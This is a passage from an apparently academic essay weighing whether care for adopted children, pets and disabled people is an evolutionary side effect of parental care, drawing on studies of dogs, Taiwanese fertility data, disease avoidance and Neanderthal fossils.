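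In *The evolution of altruistic social preferences in human groups*, Silk and House (2016) compare cooperative breeding with two other explanations of human altruism: that we inherited its basis from ancestors we share with other primates, and that it depends on our capacity for culture. They want to explain cooperation on a very large scale. Silk and House (2011), in *Evolutionary foundations of human prosocial sentiments*, had already stressed that human cooperation reaches beyond close kin and people who return favours. Shared childcare cannot explain this by itself, because marmosets share childcare but do not send food to marmosets they have never met. Burkart and colleagues partly accept this. They think shared care explains cooperation in small groups where everyone knows each other, but that large anonymous societies needed something more, such as cultural evolution.

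### Misfire or selected response?

Adoptions by apes and capuchins support the side-effect explanation. None of these animals depends on shared childcare as humans do, yet some raised infants that were unrelated or belonged to another genus. Adoption therefore does not require a history of cooperative breeding. Selection could have favoured attraction to infants because it made females better mothers, with adoption as a side effect, although this is less convincing for the male chimpanzees.

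Everyday behaviour favours the cooperative breeding hypothesis. Taï chimpanzees adopt some orphans but ignore the whimpers of infants who have mothers, whereas people routinely hold, feed and comfort babies whose mothers are sitting beside them. This tendency is much stronger in humans, as one would expect if it benefited the helpers. If it were merely a flaw in maternal care, selection should have reduced it in humans at least as much as in chimpanzees. The two explanations are also compatible. Selection may have strengthened an existing attraction to infants because it led people to help with babies in their own camp. Care for a baby from another continent would then still be a misfire of a mechanism that evolved for helping with neighbours' babies rather than for raising one's own.

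Planned adoption is harder to explain as a misfire of either kind. A kangaroo that lets the wrong joey into her pouch is responding to an animal in front of her, but a couple who apply to an adoption agency do so without the prompt of a child's face or cry. They may go through interviews, home visits and a year or more of waiting before they see a child.

A defender of the side-effect explanation can reply that people also plan to enjoy responses they know to be misplaced, such as by buying tickets to films that make them flinch. Parental mechanisms could produce a lasting desire for a child, which people then plan how to satisfy. Once the child arrives, its features and living together could build attachment, just as living together affects how people treat siblings they know to be adopted. This is plausible, but it relies heavily on foresight, beliefs about what children need and the existence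 of adoption agencies. It also explains adoption by couples who want a baby better than adoption by couples who already have children and choose a nine-year-old, who has lost most infantile features and may take years to trust them.

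## Pets

Care for pets extends the side-effect explanation further than care for adopted infants does, because carers can easily see that a pet belongs to another species. The psychologist John Archer argued that pets still receive parental care, and that giving it leaves their owners worse off.

### Pets as social parasites

Archer (1997), in *Reigning cats and dogs*, starts from how strongly people are attached to their pets. Owners search for missing animals and grieve for dead ones, much as they would for a person. They also spend a lot on their pets, and some divorcing Americans had paid up to $10,000 to win custody of one.

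Archer argues that in other animals, bonds like the one between owner and pet form between close relatives, between partners that raise young together, or where both sides benefit. Pets don't seem to fit any of these cases. A lasting relationship between two species can help both, help one without harming the other, or help one at the other's expense, and Archer puts pet-keeping in the last category, social parasitism. Domestic dogs and cats have reproduced far more successfully than their wild ancestors, while their owners spend money, time and affection that could have gone to children or other relatives, a loss that matters most when resources are scarce.

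Archer thinks pets obtain this care by triggering responses that evolved for children. He calls them cuckoos in our nests, but prefers to compare them with *Atemeles pubicolis*, a small beetle that lives in ant colonies. The beetle mimics the few touch and smell signals that control how ants treat each other, so the ants look after it. Similarly, a puppy's large eyes and high forehead make people want to care for it. Archer means this in an evolutionary sense and does not suggest that dogs plan to deceive anyone.

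Infantile features only start the relationship between owner and pet. It continues because dogs and cats are trainable and show affection, and because owners talk to them as if they understood. In *Why Do People Love Their Pets* (1997), Archer adds that pets can offer an unconditional relationship that people rarely get from each other, which helps explain why someone would still care for a fourteen-year-old dog that no longer looks like a puppy. He thinks pets exploit responses that evolved for human relationships, mainly but not only those between parent and child.

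Others make a weaker claim than Archer, who compares pets with parasites. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams describes our fondness for animals as "spillover" from mechanisms that evolved for looking after our own infants. Archer's comparison requires the owner to lose fitness and the pet to gain by prompting care, but spillover can occur without lowering the owner's fitness and without the animals having evolved to exploit people.

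The comparison between dogs and cuckoos is also imperfect. A warbler that raises a cuckoo loses its whole brood, but most dog owners can still raise children. People decide which dogs breed and neuter many of the others, whereas warblers have no control over cuckoos' breeding. Archer could reply that breeders favour puppies they find appealing, so the appeal still benefits dogs as a population even if a particular dog has no young.

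### What a dog's face can do

If pets gain by prompting parental care, people should favor animals that look more infantile. Waller, Peirce and colleagues tested this with adoptions in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage* (2013). They filmed 29 dogs, all bull terriers or similar breeds, at four British shelters while a stranger stood in front of each kennel for two minutes, holding out one hand. The researchers counted how often each dog raised its inner brow, which makes the eyes look larger, and recorded how many days it took to find a home. They left out two dogs that had waited more than 80 days.

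Among the other 27, dogs that raised their brows more often left sooner, with a correlation of −0.50 between brow raises and days of waiting. The researchers' model predicted a stay of about 50 days for a dog that raised its brows five times, 35 days for ten and 28 for fifteen. Dogs that wagged their tails longer tended to wait longer, which would be surprising if adopters were looking for friendliness.

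These results are tentative. Waller and colleagues tested twelve possible predictors and acknowledge that none would have remained significant after a standard correction for running so many tests. They did not watch the adopters meet the dogs. People also raise their inner brows when they are sad, so adopters may have responded to apparent sadness rather than to infantile looks. The dog's actual age made no reliable difference.

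Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019) argued in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* that human preferences had altered dogs' anatomy. They dissected the faces of four wolves and six dogs. The dogs routinely had the muscle that raises the inner brow, but the wolves had only a few fibres or a small tendon in its place. When a stranger filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine wolves for about two minutes each, the typical dog raised its brow ten times and the typical wolf twice. Only dogs made the most intense movements. The researchers proposed that people had taken better care of dogs that raised their brows, perhaps without realising it.

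Studies of other wild relatives of the dog have since undermined the anatomical part of this argument. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too*, found a well-developed brow muscle in ten coyotes and no significant dog ancestry in the four they tested for it. De Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domestication*, found the muscle in all 12 animals they dissected from four South American species, whose ancestors separated from those of wolves and dogs 9 to 10 million years ago. Wolves therefore probably lost a muscle that dogs kept. De Souza-Junior and colleagues also cite evidence that dogs have more fast-contracting fibres in their facial muscles than wolves do, so domestication may still have changed how the muscle works.

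Researchers also disagree about whether dogs raise their brows to communicate. *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs* reported that dogs raised their brows more often when a person faced them than when she turned her back. In *‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication* (2021), Bremhorst and colleagues compared dogs that received food from an attentive person with dogs that received it from a machine while nobody was there. The dogs raised their brows more when they were alone, and 94% of brow raises accompanied eye movements.

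These findings don't affect the spillover explanation, because a dog's face can make people feel tender whatever the muscle evolved to do. But they remove one of the best pieces of evidence that dogs evolved to exploit that tenderness. Cats may be a better example, since Waller and colleagues cite research suggesting that domestic cats have developed a purr that resembles a human infant's cry and gets them more care.

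### Mothers looking at their child and their dog

If people care for dogs and children through the same mechanism, the two should also produce similar brain activity. Stoeckel, Palley and colleagues (2014), in *Patterns of Brain Activation when Mothers View Their Own Child and Dog*, scanned 14 mothers as they looked at photographs of their own child and dog and of an unfamiliar child and dog. Each mother had a child aged 2 to 10 and had owned a dog for at least two years. They rated the pictures of their own dog as about as pleasant and exciting as those of their own child.

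Compared with a screen showing only a cross, photographs of the woman's own child and dog activated many of the same brain regions, including the amygdala and others involved in emotion and reward. Only photographs of the child activated a part of the midbrain involved in reward and attachment. Every region that responded to the dog also responded to the child.

Archer would expect this overlap, but it doesn't show that the shared response is parental. The women saw no photographs of a husband or close friend, which might have activated the same regions. The researchers also looked only at regions that earlier work had linked to mothers' bonds with their children or to recognising faces.

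The difference in the midbrain is uncertain too, because the analysis of all four sets of photographs found no reliable difference between children and dogs in any region. A separate comparison also found no region that responded more to the woman's own dog than to an unfamiliar one. The study had 14 participants, so it could easily have missed real differences of either kind.

### Do pets take the place of children?

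In 2022 Pope Francis complained that dogs and cats were taking the place of children. Stewart-Williams cites two findings that seem to support him, though neither shows that the people with pets are the ones without children. People in American states with lower birth rates search Google more for cats and less for pregnancy, and spending on pets in the United States has soared over three decades as the birth rate fell. Other changes could have caused both trends. *All in the Family* (2025), a review of pets and family structure, points to falling wages among young American men and to more young adults living with their parents. These changes may make parenthood less likely and life with a pet more normal.

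People in Taiwan now register more new pets each year than they have babies. This national trend can mislead, because people with children are more likely than others to have a registered dog. *Cats, Dogs, and Babies*, a working paper by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), linked the pet register to tax records covering 23 million people. It found that about 5.6% of people with children had a registered dog, compared with 3.0% of people without. The gap shrank to 0.9 percentage points after adjusting for income, age, household size and similar factors. Cat owners, by contrast, were less likely than others to have children.

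The researchers then followed people over time and found that those who adopted a dog became about 33% more likely to have a child afterwards than people who adopted one later. This increase was concentrated among people who had no children yet, while among those who already had children, fewer births followed the adoption of a dog. Chen and colleagues suggest that couples use a dog as a "practice child". But a couple who have moved in together and want a baby soon may get a dog first, in which case the dog did not cause the birth. Comparing earlier adopters with later ones removes differences between people who want dogs and people who never do, but not differences in when couples feel ready for a family.

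A change in government policy can avoid this problem because couples did not choose its timing. As Taiwan introduced cash bonuses for newborns in stages, people became about 21% more likely to get a new dog. Some may have spent the bonus on the dog. The researchers used prizes from a shopping-receipt lottery to estimate the effect of extra income, and still concluded that dogs and babies go together. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that people were much less likely to adopt a dog after the birth of a child.

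If Archer is right that pets reduce their owners' reproduction, dog owners should have fewer children than they would without dogs. The Taiwanese results count against this for first children and may support it for later ones. In either case, they are a poor guide to our ancestors, because modern couples, unlike foragers, have contraception and buy dog food. Even in Taiwan, couples who have a child soon after getting a dog may be having the same number of children they would have had anyway, only earlier.

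A national survey cited in *My Little Son, My Everything* (2025) found that 16% of Hungarian dog owners saw their dog as a child. The same paper notes that childlessness in Hungary is often involuntary, so some owners may have turned to a dog because they could not have a baby. *Pet Attachment and Its Impact on Family Planning in Singapore* interviewed 26 households with pets. Eleven said their pet had influenced their decisions about having children, making some keener and others less keen.

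Scientific American's *Dog and Cat ‘Moms’ and ‘Dads’ Really Are Parenting Their Pets* describes an anthropologist's online survey of 917 American pet owners. Owners without children were more attached to their pets than parents were, and more likely to describe the relationship with words such as "parent" and "kids". In earlier interviews, however, 28 owners who had chosen not to have children often used such words only as shorthand, and stressed that animals and children have different needs.

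In *Why Are You Keeping a Brachycephalic Dog* (2026), some owners of flat-faced dogs described the dog as a best friend, a soulmate or a kind of partner rather than a child. These breeds have some of the most babyish faces of any dog, so a babyish face doesn't ensure that an owner thinks of the animal as a baby. Chen and colleagues also found that people were more likely to get a pet after losing an adult's company through divorce or the death of a spouse or adult child.

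Like Hrdy, the ethologist Enikő Kubinyi bases her explanation on shared childcare. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why People See Their Pets as Family Members* (2025), she argues that as families shrank and relatives moved apart, people redirected their instinct to help with other people's children towards dogs. The anthropologist in Scientific American makes a similar proposal. Neither explains why an adult with spare time would choose a puppy over a neighbour's baby, although a puppy is easier to obtain and the owner can keep it.

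### Could keeping a pet benefit the owner?

*Biology, Culture, and the Origins of Pet-Keeping* (Herzog, 2014) reviews three versions of some researchers' view that pet-keeping is itself an adaptation, and finds little support for any of them.

One explanation for keeping pets is that they improve their owners' health. In 1980 Friedmann and colleagues found that heart attack patients with pets were more likely to survive the following year than patients without. Later studies linked pets to lower blood pressure, less loneliness and fewer visits to the doctor. But other studies found that owners had more depression, insomnia and panic attacks than non-owners, and Herzog found no evidence that owners live longer. Dogs also bite about four and a half million Americans a year, and more than 85,000 suffer serious injuries by tripping over a pet. John Bradshaw, one of the first researchers to study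 pet ownership, told the Sun Journal in *Why do we love pets* (2018) that a well-behaved pet reduces stress, but he does not think it helps its owner live longer.

Healthy people may also be more likely to get a dog, since dogs need walking. Even if owning a dog did improve a seventy-year-old patient's health, that would do little to explain why the behaviour evolved.

Another proposal is that looking after an animal shows a potential partner that one would be a good parent. Guéguen and Ciccotti had a handsome man ask 240 women in a public place for their phone numbers. When he was alone, 10% agreed, compared with 30% when he had a dog with him. In an Israeli study, women found men more attractive when the description included a dog, especially if the men were described as more interested in sex than in family life. Neither study measured whether dog owners have more children or make better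 parents. The dog could also have helped by making a stranger seem safer or by giving people something to talk about.

Bradshaw and Paul suggested in 2010 that caring for animals teaches people empathy and skills that they later use with children. Some studies have found more empathy in children with pets, but this may be because empathetic children are more likely to ask for a pet. Herzog considered the idea reasonable but found no direct evidence for it. The births that follow dog adoption in Taiwan would fit the idea, but nobody has shown that the couples who adopted dogs raised their children better.

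### Culture and fashion

Herzog also thinks that pet-keeping can't be explained only as a byproduct of parental care. All mammals raise their young, but he found no other species that keeps pets in the wild, apart from the Brazilian capuchins that raised a marmoset while people were feeding them. Wild chimpanzees sometimes catch small animals and play with them, but so roughly that the animals die.

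Captive animals can also become attached to other species, so this capacity is not unique to humans. In one experiment, six of 18 kittens raised with rats became strongly attached to them. In another, young rhesus monkeys that had lived with a dog for several months nearly always chose its company over that of another monkey. Other animals may lack the culture needed to keep pets, as Herzog thinks, or perhaps only the spare food and safety.

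Societies also differ greatly in how they treat animals. Gray and Young examined records of 60 societies and found dogs in 53, but people regarded them as pets in only 22. People fed dogs adequately and let them indoors in seven societies, and played with them in three. The Kiembu of Kenya keep dogs as guards but do not play with them, and their language has no word for "pet". In Britain and the United States, ordinary people took up pet-keeping only in the past 200 years. Care on the modern scale may be too recent for selection to have acted on it much, whether it helps or harms the owner.

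The choice of animal can follow fashion. Americans registered 2,526 Irish setter puppies in 1961 and 61,549 in 1974, but ten years later registrations had fallen to 7% of their peak. Dalmatian registrations rose from 8,170 to 42,816 a year in the eight years after Disney re-released *101 Dalmatians* in 1985. Herzog and colleagues found that a model in which people copy each other at random could explain most changes in breed popularity. Well-behaved breeds were no more popular than others. Popular breeds tended to have more inherited disorders, though vets may have studied them more closely.

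The evidence about breeds is weaker than it looks because it concerns which dogs people choose, not why they care for them afterwards. Herzog notes that the popularity of baby names rises and falls in much the same way, but that isn't evidence that parents love their babies because of fashion.

The differences between societies are a more serious challenge, but people everywhere could share a disposition that their cultures encourage, redirect or suppress. Herzog himself cites Elizabeth Paul's comparison of pets to cheesecake. Only some cultures make cheesecake, and tastes in it change, but people enjoy it because they evolved to like sugar and fat. Herzog accepts that parental urges were necessary for pet-keeping and denies only that they were sufficient.

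This reply could be used to explain any pattern. It would be more convincing if people who grew up without affectionate pet-keeping still felt tenderness towards puppies, or if the animals that people treat most like family usually had infantile features. The evidence on the second point is mixed. Dogs and cats fit well, but people have also kept tortoises, caimans and giant beetles. Some of their owners may admire them rather than feel tender towards them.

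The researcher James Serpell argues that anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human thoughts and feelings to animals, led people to keep pets. A hunter who can imagine what a deer will do next is more likely to catch it, but may also start to feel sorry for it. Pet-keeping would then be a side effect of understanding other minds rather than of parental care. Epley and colleagues made people feel lonely and found that they attributed more human qualities to their pets. This fits a desire for company at least as well as a parental urge.

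Some animals also benefit their keepers. In most of the 22 societies that regarded dogs as pets, people still kept them mainly for work such as hunting, herding and guarding. A hunting dog that brings in more food than it eats reciprocates its owner's care, so the owner has a reason to feed it even without parental feelings. Company is also a benefit, but the mixed evidence on health gives little reason to think that it raises the owner's fitness.

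The owner of an old dog that guarded the house for ten years may feel she owes it an operation, even though it can do little more for her. That sense of debt is more likely to come from how people return favours than from how they care for infants.

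## Disabled, injured and chronically ill people

Most disabled people give as well as receive. They earn wages, bring up children, look after ageing parents and listen to their friends' troubles, and many need no more help than anyone else. The side-effect explanation concerns only care that the carer does not expect to be reciprocated, such as a mother washing and feeding a profoundly disabled son for fifty years.

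Even with that restriction, the word "non-reciprocator" is open to objection, because it invites people to judge from someone's body how much they can contribute. Dettwyler (1991), in *Can paleopathology provide evidence for "compassion"?*, criticised archaeologists for tending to treat physical traits as the sole measure of productive ability, and so assuming that prehistoric people with impairments had to be supported by everyone else. Someone who cannot hunt may still make tools, mind children or remember where the group found water in the last drought. The profoundly disabled son may give his mother affection that she values more than any practical help. Affection can help a carer continue, but nobody has shown that it raises her fitness, so the term is still useful for asking why such care evolved, even though it poorly describes anyone's place in a family.

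Dependence can also be temporary. *Implications of Pathology Risk and Disability Care for Human Life History Evolution* describes Sugiyama's study of the Shiwiar, who hunt, fish and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon with little access to Western medicine. He asked 17 villagers how long each illness or injury had kept them from leaving the house to forage or garden. At some point, 16 had been unable to do so for at least a week, and 11 for about a month or longer. Nearly all had therefore relied on other people for food for a time.

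### What the parental account predicts

If care for disabled people comes from parental mechanisms, it should increase with helplessness, distress and infantile features. Preston would add that the need must be immediate and the helper must know what to do. A three-year-old who cannot sit up shows all the main cues, since she has a small child's face, cries when uncomfortable and plainly depends on adults. A man of forty whose face was badly burned years ago shows almost none, because his face has adult proportions and he can dress himself, drive and go to work. The parental account therefore predicts much more tenderness towards the child and gives little reason to expect any special tenderness towards the man.

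Facial abnormalities and signs of illness make infants seem less cute. If the child's condition affects her looks, a stranger who responded only to the baby schema would feel less for her than for a healthy child who needed less help. To feel as much for her, the stranger would also have to respond to her helplessness.

People with long-term illnesses are another difficult case. Someone with constant back pain or severe fatigue may look well, have no infantile features and have stopped complaining years ago. Friends who help her act on what she has told them. This fits Batson's version of the parental account, in which people recognise a need by understanding another person's mind, much better than a version in which visible cues alone prompt care.

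Some disabled adults might continue to prompt parental care because they look childlike. People with Down syndrome, for example, often have a small nose, a rounded face and a short stature. But most disabilities don't change the proportions of the face, and a childlike appearance may not make people want to care for an adult. The psychologist Leslie Zebrowitz explains responses to baby-faced adults as *overgeneralisation*, in which people attribute to the adult the qualities they associate with children. An employer may do this without wanting to look after the adult.

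There is some evidence linking the response to infant-like faces with parental feeling. Buckels and colleagues found in 2015 that childless people with stronger parental inclinations formed more positive impressions of baby-faced men. But a good impression does not necessarily lead to care, and Blankenship and colleagues found little evidence that an infant-like face increases concern for someone in need. The response can also harm the people who receive help. Someone who sees an adult with Down syndrome as a large child may help him readily but ignore his views on where he lives or whom he marries.

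### When people keep their distance

Visible disability can also make people stay away. *Evolved Disease-Avoidance Processes and Contemporary Anti-Social Behavior* (Park, Faulkner and Schaller, 2003) explained this as a side effect of a different mechanism, which protects people from infection. Many contagious diseases cause sores, discoloured skin or odd movements, so ancestors who avoided people with such signs would have caught fewer diseases. They could not reliably tell a contagious condition from an old injury, but avoiding a healthy person usually did them little harm, while sitting beside an infected one could kill them. Selection would then have favoured a mechanism that treats almost any unusual feature as a sign of disease, just as it can favour a parent that accepts almost any chick. An observer may therefore draw back from a man with one leg even though she knows he lost the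 other in a car accident.

People avoid those with visible disabilities, though they often hide it. In 1979 Snyder and colleagues let participants choose whether to watch a film beside a person with a disability or a person without one. Most sat beside the disabled person when they had no excuse not to, but a large majority sat elsewhere when they could pass off their choice as a preference for a different film. In other experiments, people kept further away from a disabled person or ended an interview sooner. These results don't show that people were avoiding disease, since they might just have worried about saying the wrong thing.

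Park and colleagues therefore tested whether people who worry more about infection also avoid disabled people more. They asked 101 Canadian undergraduates how vulnerable they felt to disease and how much they disliked situations such as sharing a water bottle. Students who scored higher were less likely to report having a disabled friend (correlation −0.26) or a disabled relative (−0.21). Living with a disabled relative might make people worry less about illness, but the researchers argued that this effect should be weaker for friends, whom students see less. Because the correlation was slightly stronger for friends, they suggested that worried students also avoid befriending disabled people. However, the 0.05 difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

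Their other study used a computer task in which students pressed one of two keys to sort words into "health" and "disease" and well-known people into "disabled" and "able-bodied". Someone who associates disability with disease should respond faster when those two categories share a key than when disability and health do. Before the task, some students read news items about contagious diseases, such as a possible hepatitis outbreak, and the rest read about conditions that do not spread, such as diabetes. Among 29 students of European heritage, the difference in response time was 462 milliseconds for those who had read about contagious diseases and 300 for the rest. Reading about contagion did not strengthen the association between disability and unpleasant things in general, which suggests that the effect was specific to disease.

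Among 45 students of East Asian heritage, reading about contagion made no such difference. The researchers suggested that East Asian traditions place less emphasis on diseases passing from person to person, but they called this speculative. An effect found in 29 people but not in a larger group from the same university is weak evidence for a universal mechanism. The task also measured how quickly students associated two ideas, rather than whether they would avoid anyone.

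A better test is whether people mind touching a disabled person more than talking to one, since touch is more likely to spread disease. *Disease-avoidance processes and stigmatization* reports two studies in which participants did mind touch more when the person had leprosy, an amputated leg or obesity. Participants were also uncomfortable with a criminal, but not particularly about touch. This follow-up supports the central idea but did not repeat the experiment with the news items.

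Park and colleagues accept that disability also prompts pity, compassion and a wish to help. The same person may therefore prompt both care and avoidance, as pups do in a virgin rat, and familiarity may tip the balance towards care in people as it does in rats. If so, avoidance should be strongest between strangers, where the side-effect explanation depends most on care outweighing avoidance. Among children at summer camp, those with visible disabilities were the least popular companions, so a child's face does not always prevent avoidance.

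### Shanidar 1 and the child from Cova Negra

Some archaeologists think people were caring for disabled companions tens of thousands of years ago. Their best-known example is Shanidar 1, a Neanderthal man who lived in what is now Iraq about 50,000 years ago and died aged between 40 and 50. His right arm was withered and ended above the elbow. A blow had crushed his left eye socket, probably damaging his sight, and injuries to his right leg and foot had changed the way he walked.

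Trinkaus and Villotte (2017), in *External auditory exostoses and hearing loss in the Shanidar 1 Neandertal*, added deafness to Shanidar 1's known impairments. Bony growths crossed the opening of his right ear canal and blocked much of the left. Wax and dirt would have collected behind them, leaving him effectively deaf on the right side and probably hard of hearing on the left. Trinkaus had examined the ears only by eye, in Baghdad in the 1970s, so he could not see how far the growths extended inwards. Trinkaus and Villotte argue that he would have had trouble hunting and would have been very vulnerable to predators when alone.

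Comparison with other primates gives good reason for caution about inferring care from survival. According to Science News' *Care-Worn Fossils*, David DeGusta raised this objection to a claim about another Neanderthal, whose jaw showed severe tooth loss and disease. Wild monkeys and apes survive damage as bad or worse, and nobody takes this as evidence that their companions look after them. Trinkaus and Villotte concede that apes can manage with one eye, or without a hand or foot lost in a snare. They argue instead from the combination of Shanidar 1's impairments, any one of which he might have survived unaided. That is reasonable, but it depends on judging how the impairments added up, and there is no group of similarly injured apes for comparison. Shanidar 1 may also have spent years helping others before he needed help himself.

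A small child is a better test, because it has had no chance to earn care by helping others. *The child who lived* (Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a piece of bone from the right side of a child's skull, found among animal remains from the Cova Negra cave in Spain. Scans showed that one of the balance canals in the inner ear was abnormally wide and the bone inside it too small. The cochlea, the part used for hearing, was small, and a channel leading from the inner ear was greatly enlarged. These abnormalities would have caused severe hearing loss and attacks of disabling vertigo. Of the six syndromes the researchers considered, only Down syndrome fitted all the abnormalities. They concluded from the bone's development that the child was at least six years old at death.

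Several steps in this argument are uncertain. The bone came from a disturbed, undated layer with tools from more than one period. The often-quoted range of 273,000 to 146,000 years ago belongs to other human remains from the cave. A statistical comparison of the balance canals gave a 94% probability that the child was a Neanderthal. But *Bony labyrinth morphology reveals deep population history and isolation among Homo sapiens* found 13 unusual modern human ears whose shape was closer to that of Neanderthals, and the Cova Negra ear fell within their range. The child's species is therefore less certain, although a disabled child who reached six would be of interest either way.

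The argument for care depends on how long the Cova Negra child lived. *Cases of trisomy 21 and trisomy 18 among historic and prehistoric individuals* screened the DNA of 9,855 people from past populations, found six with Down syndrome and confirmed one case already known. None had lived beyond 16 months. Conde-Valverde and colleagues also cite a wild chimpanzee infant with Down syndrome, whose mother kept her alive for 23 months with the help of an older daughter. The infant died after the daughter stopped helping in order to look after her own baby. Conde-Valverde and colleagues concluded that the Cova Negra child must have needed more care than a mother could provide alone while the group kept moving.

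This is plausible, but the babies in the DNA study may have had heart defects, which are common in Down syndrome and which carrying and feeding could not have cured. The Cova Negra child may not have had such a defect, or may have had milder symptoms than the ear suggests. The case is also weak evidence about unrelated carers. Mothers raise healthy children for years without repayment too, and this mother's helpers, if she had any, were probably relatives. The find therefore fits ordinary parental care, perhaps with other adults sharing the work.

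### Does survival show compassion?

The archaeologist Lorna Tilley has developed a step-by-step method for inferring care from skeletons. A researcher identifies the condition, works out what the person could not have done, and asks what help they would have needed to live as long as they did. The archaeologist Penny Spikins, together with Tilley and others, has argued that Neanderthals looked after the sick and injured out of genuine concern rather than because they calculated that they would get something in return.

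Dettwyler rejected conclusions of this kind. A skeleton can show that someone lived with a serious impairment, but not how the group felt about them or how good their life was. People may have fed a man because he was a skilled toolmaker, because they feared his brothers or because custom required it. They may also have treated him badly. She questioned the assumption that keeping a disabled person alive is always right, as well as assumptions about how many unproductive members a group normally has. Doat notes in *Handicap, compassion et soin* that disability scholars have also extensively criticised the notion of compassion.

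Dettwyler's objection about motives is right, and it applies to living carers too, since a nurse may work from tenderness, duty or a need for wages. But the debate between "compassion" and "reciprocal selfishness" confuses a motive with the reason it evolved. Even if archaeologists could show that Neanderthals were compassionate, we would still not know whether their compassion evolved through parental care, kinship or exchange.

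### Relatives who will recover and relatives who will not

Kin selection explains much of the help that injured people receive. If an aunt's food keeps her twenty-year-old niece alive while a broken leg heals, the aunt can benefit genetically through the children her niece later has. Keeping a nephew alive brings her no such benefit if he will never have children or help relatives raise theirs.

Growing up together is just as strong a cue to kinship when one sibling has a profound disability. A brother who takes over the sibling's care after their mother's death could therefore be following a general inclination to help kin, even though doing so no longer raises his inclusive fitness. This would also be a misfire, but of the inclination to help kin rather than of parental care. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare equally close relatives who differ in how helpless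 they seem, and equally helpless people who differ in how closely they are related to the carer. If the care is a side effect of parental care, helplessness should increase it even for a stranger.

A mother who cares for her profoundly disabled son is caring for her own child, so we don't need to explain how her care spread to other people's children, only why it continues when he has no prospect of giving her grandchildren. She became attached to him when he was a newborn who showed all the normal cues. Selection can favour parents that abandon young with poor prospects, and some human societies have allowed parents to abandon newborns with severe impairments. But selection could have had much less influence on what a mother does decades later, because few such children would have lived that long. Conde-Valverde and colleagues report that life expectancy with Down syndrome was only nine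 years in 1929 and now exceeds sixty in rich countries. Parental attachment evolved for the care of one's own children, but it probably did not adapt to situations like fifty years of caring for a profoundly disabled son.

### Care as insurance

Helping someone who is injured could also be a form of insurance, if it makes others more likely to help when the helper is injured. But *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1996) compares injured people to loan applicants who are poor credit risks. Banks prefer to lend to customers who can easily repay, so the people who most need money are the least likely to get it. Similarly, a forager with a snakebite needs food just when he can offer nothing for it, and he may die before he can return the help.

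They answer that people evolved to become hard to replace. If a man is the only person who knows how to treat fevers, or is someone's closest friend, those who would miss him have a reason to keep him alive through bad times without waiting for a particular favour in return.

Injury is common enough among the Shiwiar for such protection to matter. Sugiyama recorded 678 injuries and illnesses in 40 people, including machete wounds, infections and bites. In the group of 17 whose periods of disability he could measure, eight snakebites caused a total of 502 days of disability. Nine of the 17 had been unable to work for a month or more before they had any children. Sugiyama assumed that they would have died without help, because they could not gather their own food. On that assumption, 46 of the group's 54 children would not have been born without such help.

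The assumption is rough, since some people might have survived a month on very little, and he could interview only survivors. But even if he overestimated the danger, the figures suggest that someone who was never helped would have run a serious risk of dying without descendants. The whole village also depends on its providers for food. *Productivity loss associated with functional disability in a contemporary small-scale subsistence population* reports that illness or injury keeps Yora men in Peru from foraging on 11% of days. Sugiyama reports that a long injury to the best Yora hunter would cut everyone's protein by about 37%. Neighbours who feed him while he recovers may simply be protecting their own future food supply.

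These data cannot separate insurance from kin selection, because the Shiwiar are closely related to most of the people they see every day. Someone who feeds an injured cousin may gain through both the cousin's children and later help. Insurance is most useful for explaining care between unrelated friends and neighbours.

It explains much less about people who have never been able to help. Let *c* be what a helper gives up, *b* what the same help would be worth to her if she were injured, and *p* the chance that she will need it and that this recipient will be able and willing to provide it. As insurance, helping pays if

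*p* × *b* > *c*

Suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 10. If the helper has a 60% chance of a serious injury later, and the recipient has a 50% chance of recovering and helping her when she is injured, *p* is 0.3 and the expected return is 3. If the recipient is a man whose disability has prevented him from helping since birth and always will, *p* is zero, so the return is zero however valuable help would be to the helper.

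Permanent injury is an intermediate case. A hunter paralysed at thirty will not be able to return his companions' help by hunting, but they may still have an interest in supporting him. If they abandoned everyone who could not recover, none of them could count on help after the worst injuries. A custom of caring for people who have already contributed can therefore benefit everyone who takes part. This explanation does not extend to people disabled from birth, who had no chance to contribute beforehand.

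A defender of the insurance explanation could treat his parents as the insured. Neighbours who help with one family's disabled child might expect help from other families if they have one themselves, which would make parenthood less risky for all of them. But a neighbour who accepted such help and never gave it would do better, unless others noticed and refused to help him, so this version depends on reputation as well as on the risk of misfortune. It also explains help between families in the same community more easily than care for a stranger in a distant hospital.

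### How much of this care is parental?

The parental account is strongest in explaining why parents care for a child with a lifelong disability. It identifies a mechanism that we know exists and that starts without any promise of repayment. It adds least in explaining why people help an injured adult who has relatives and friends around him and is likely to recover, since kin selection and insurance both already predict that help.

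Unrelated carers are the hardest to assess. A care worker who looks after a disabled man of fifty is not related to him, can expect no future favour from him and sees no infantile features in him. Of the evolutionary explanations, only the parental one then offers a reason for tenderness, which is his helplessness. Days of washing and feeding him may also turn any unease into attachment. But the parental account is the best candidate mainly because the others fail. The care worker also has wages, training and beliefs about what people owe each other, and arguments about disabled people's rights may have influenced those beliefs. No study has shown that parental mechanisms, rather than these other reasons, keep her at work.

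People who avoid the man with the burned face may be acting on a mechanism just as old as parental care, and he may show few cues that would counter it. If they overcome their unease because they think it is unfair to him, their sense of fairness needs a separate explanation.

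## Side effect, adaptation or cultural achievement

The argument that care for people who cannot reciprocate is a side effect relies largely on ruling out benefits to the carer, who often gains no grandchildren, favours or better health from it. Biologists expect more evidence than this before they accept that a trait is a byproduct.

### How to recognise a byproduct

In 1979 Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin compared byproducts to the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering spaces left where a dome rests on rounded arches. Anyone who puts a dome on rounded arches gets spandrels, though the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the spaces for the mosaics. Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, described spandrels as necessary byproducts of another design decision.

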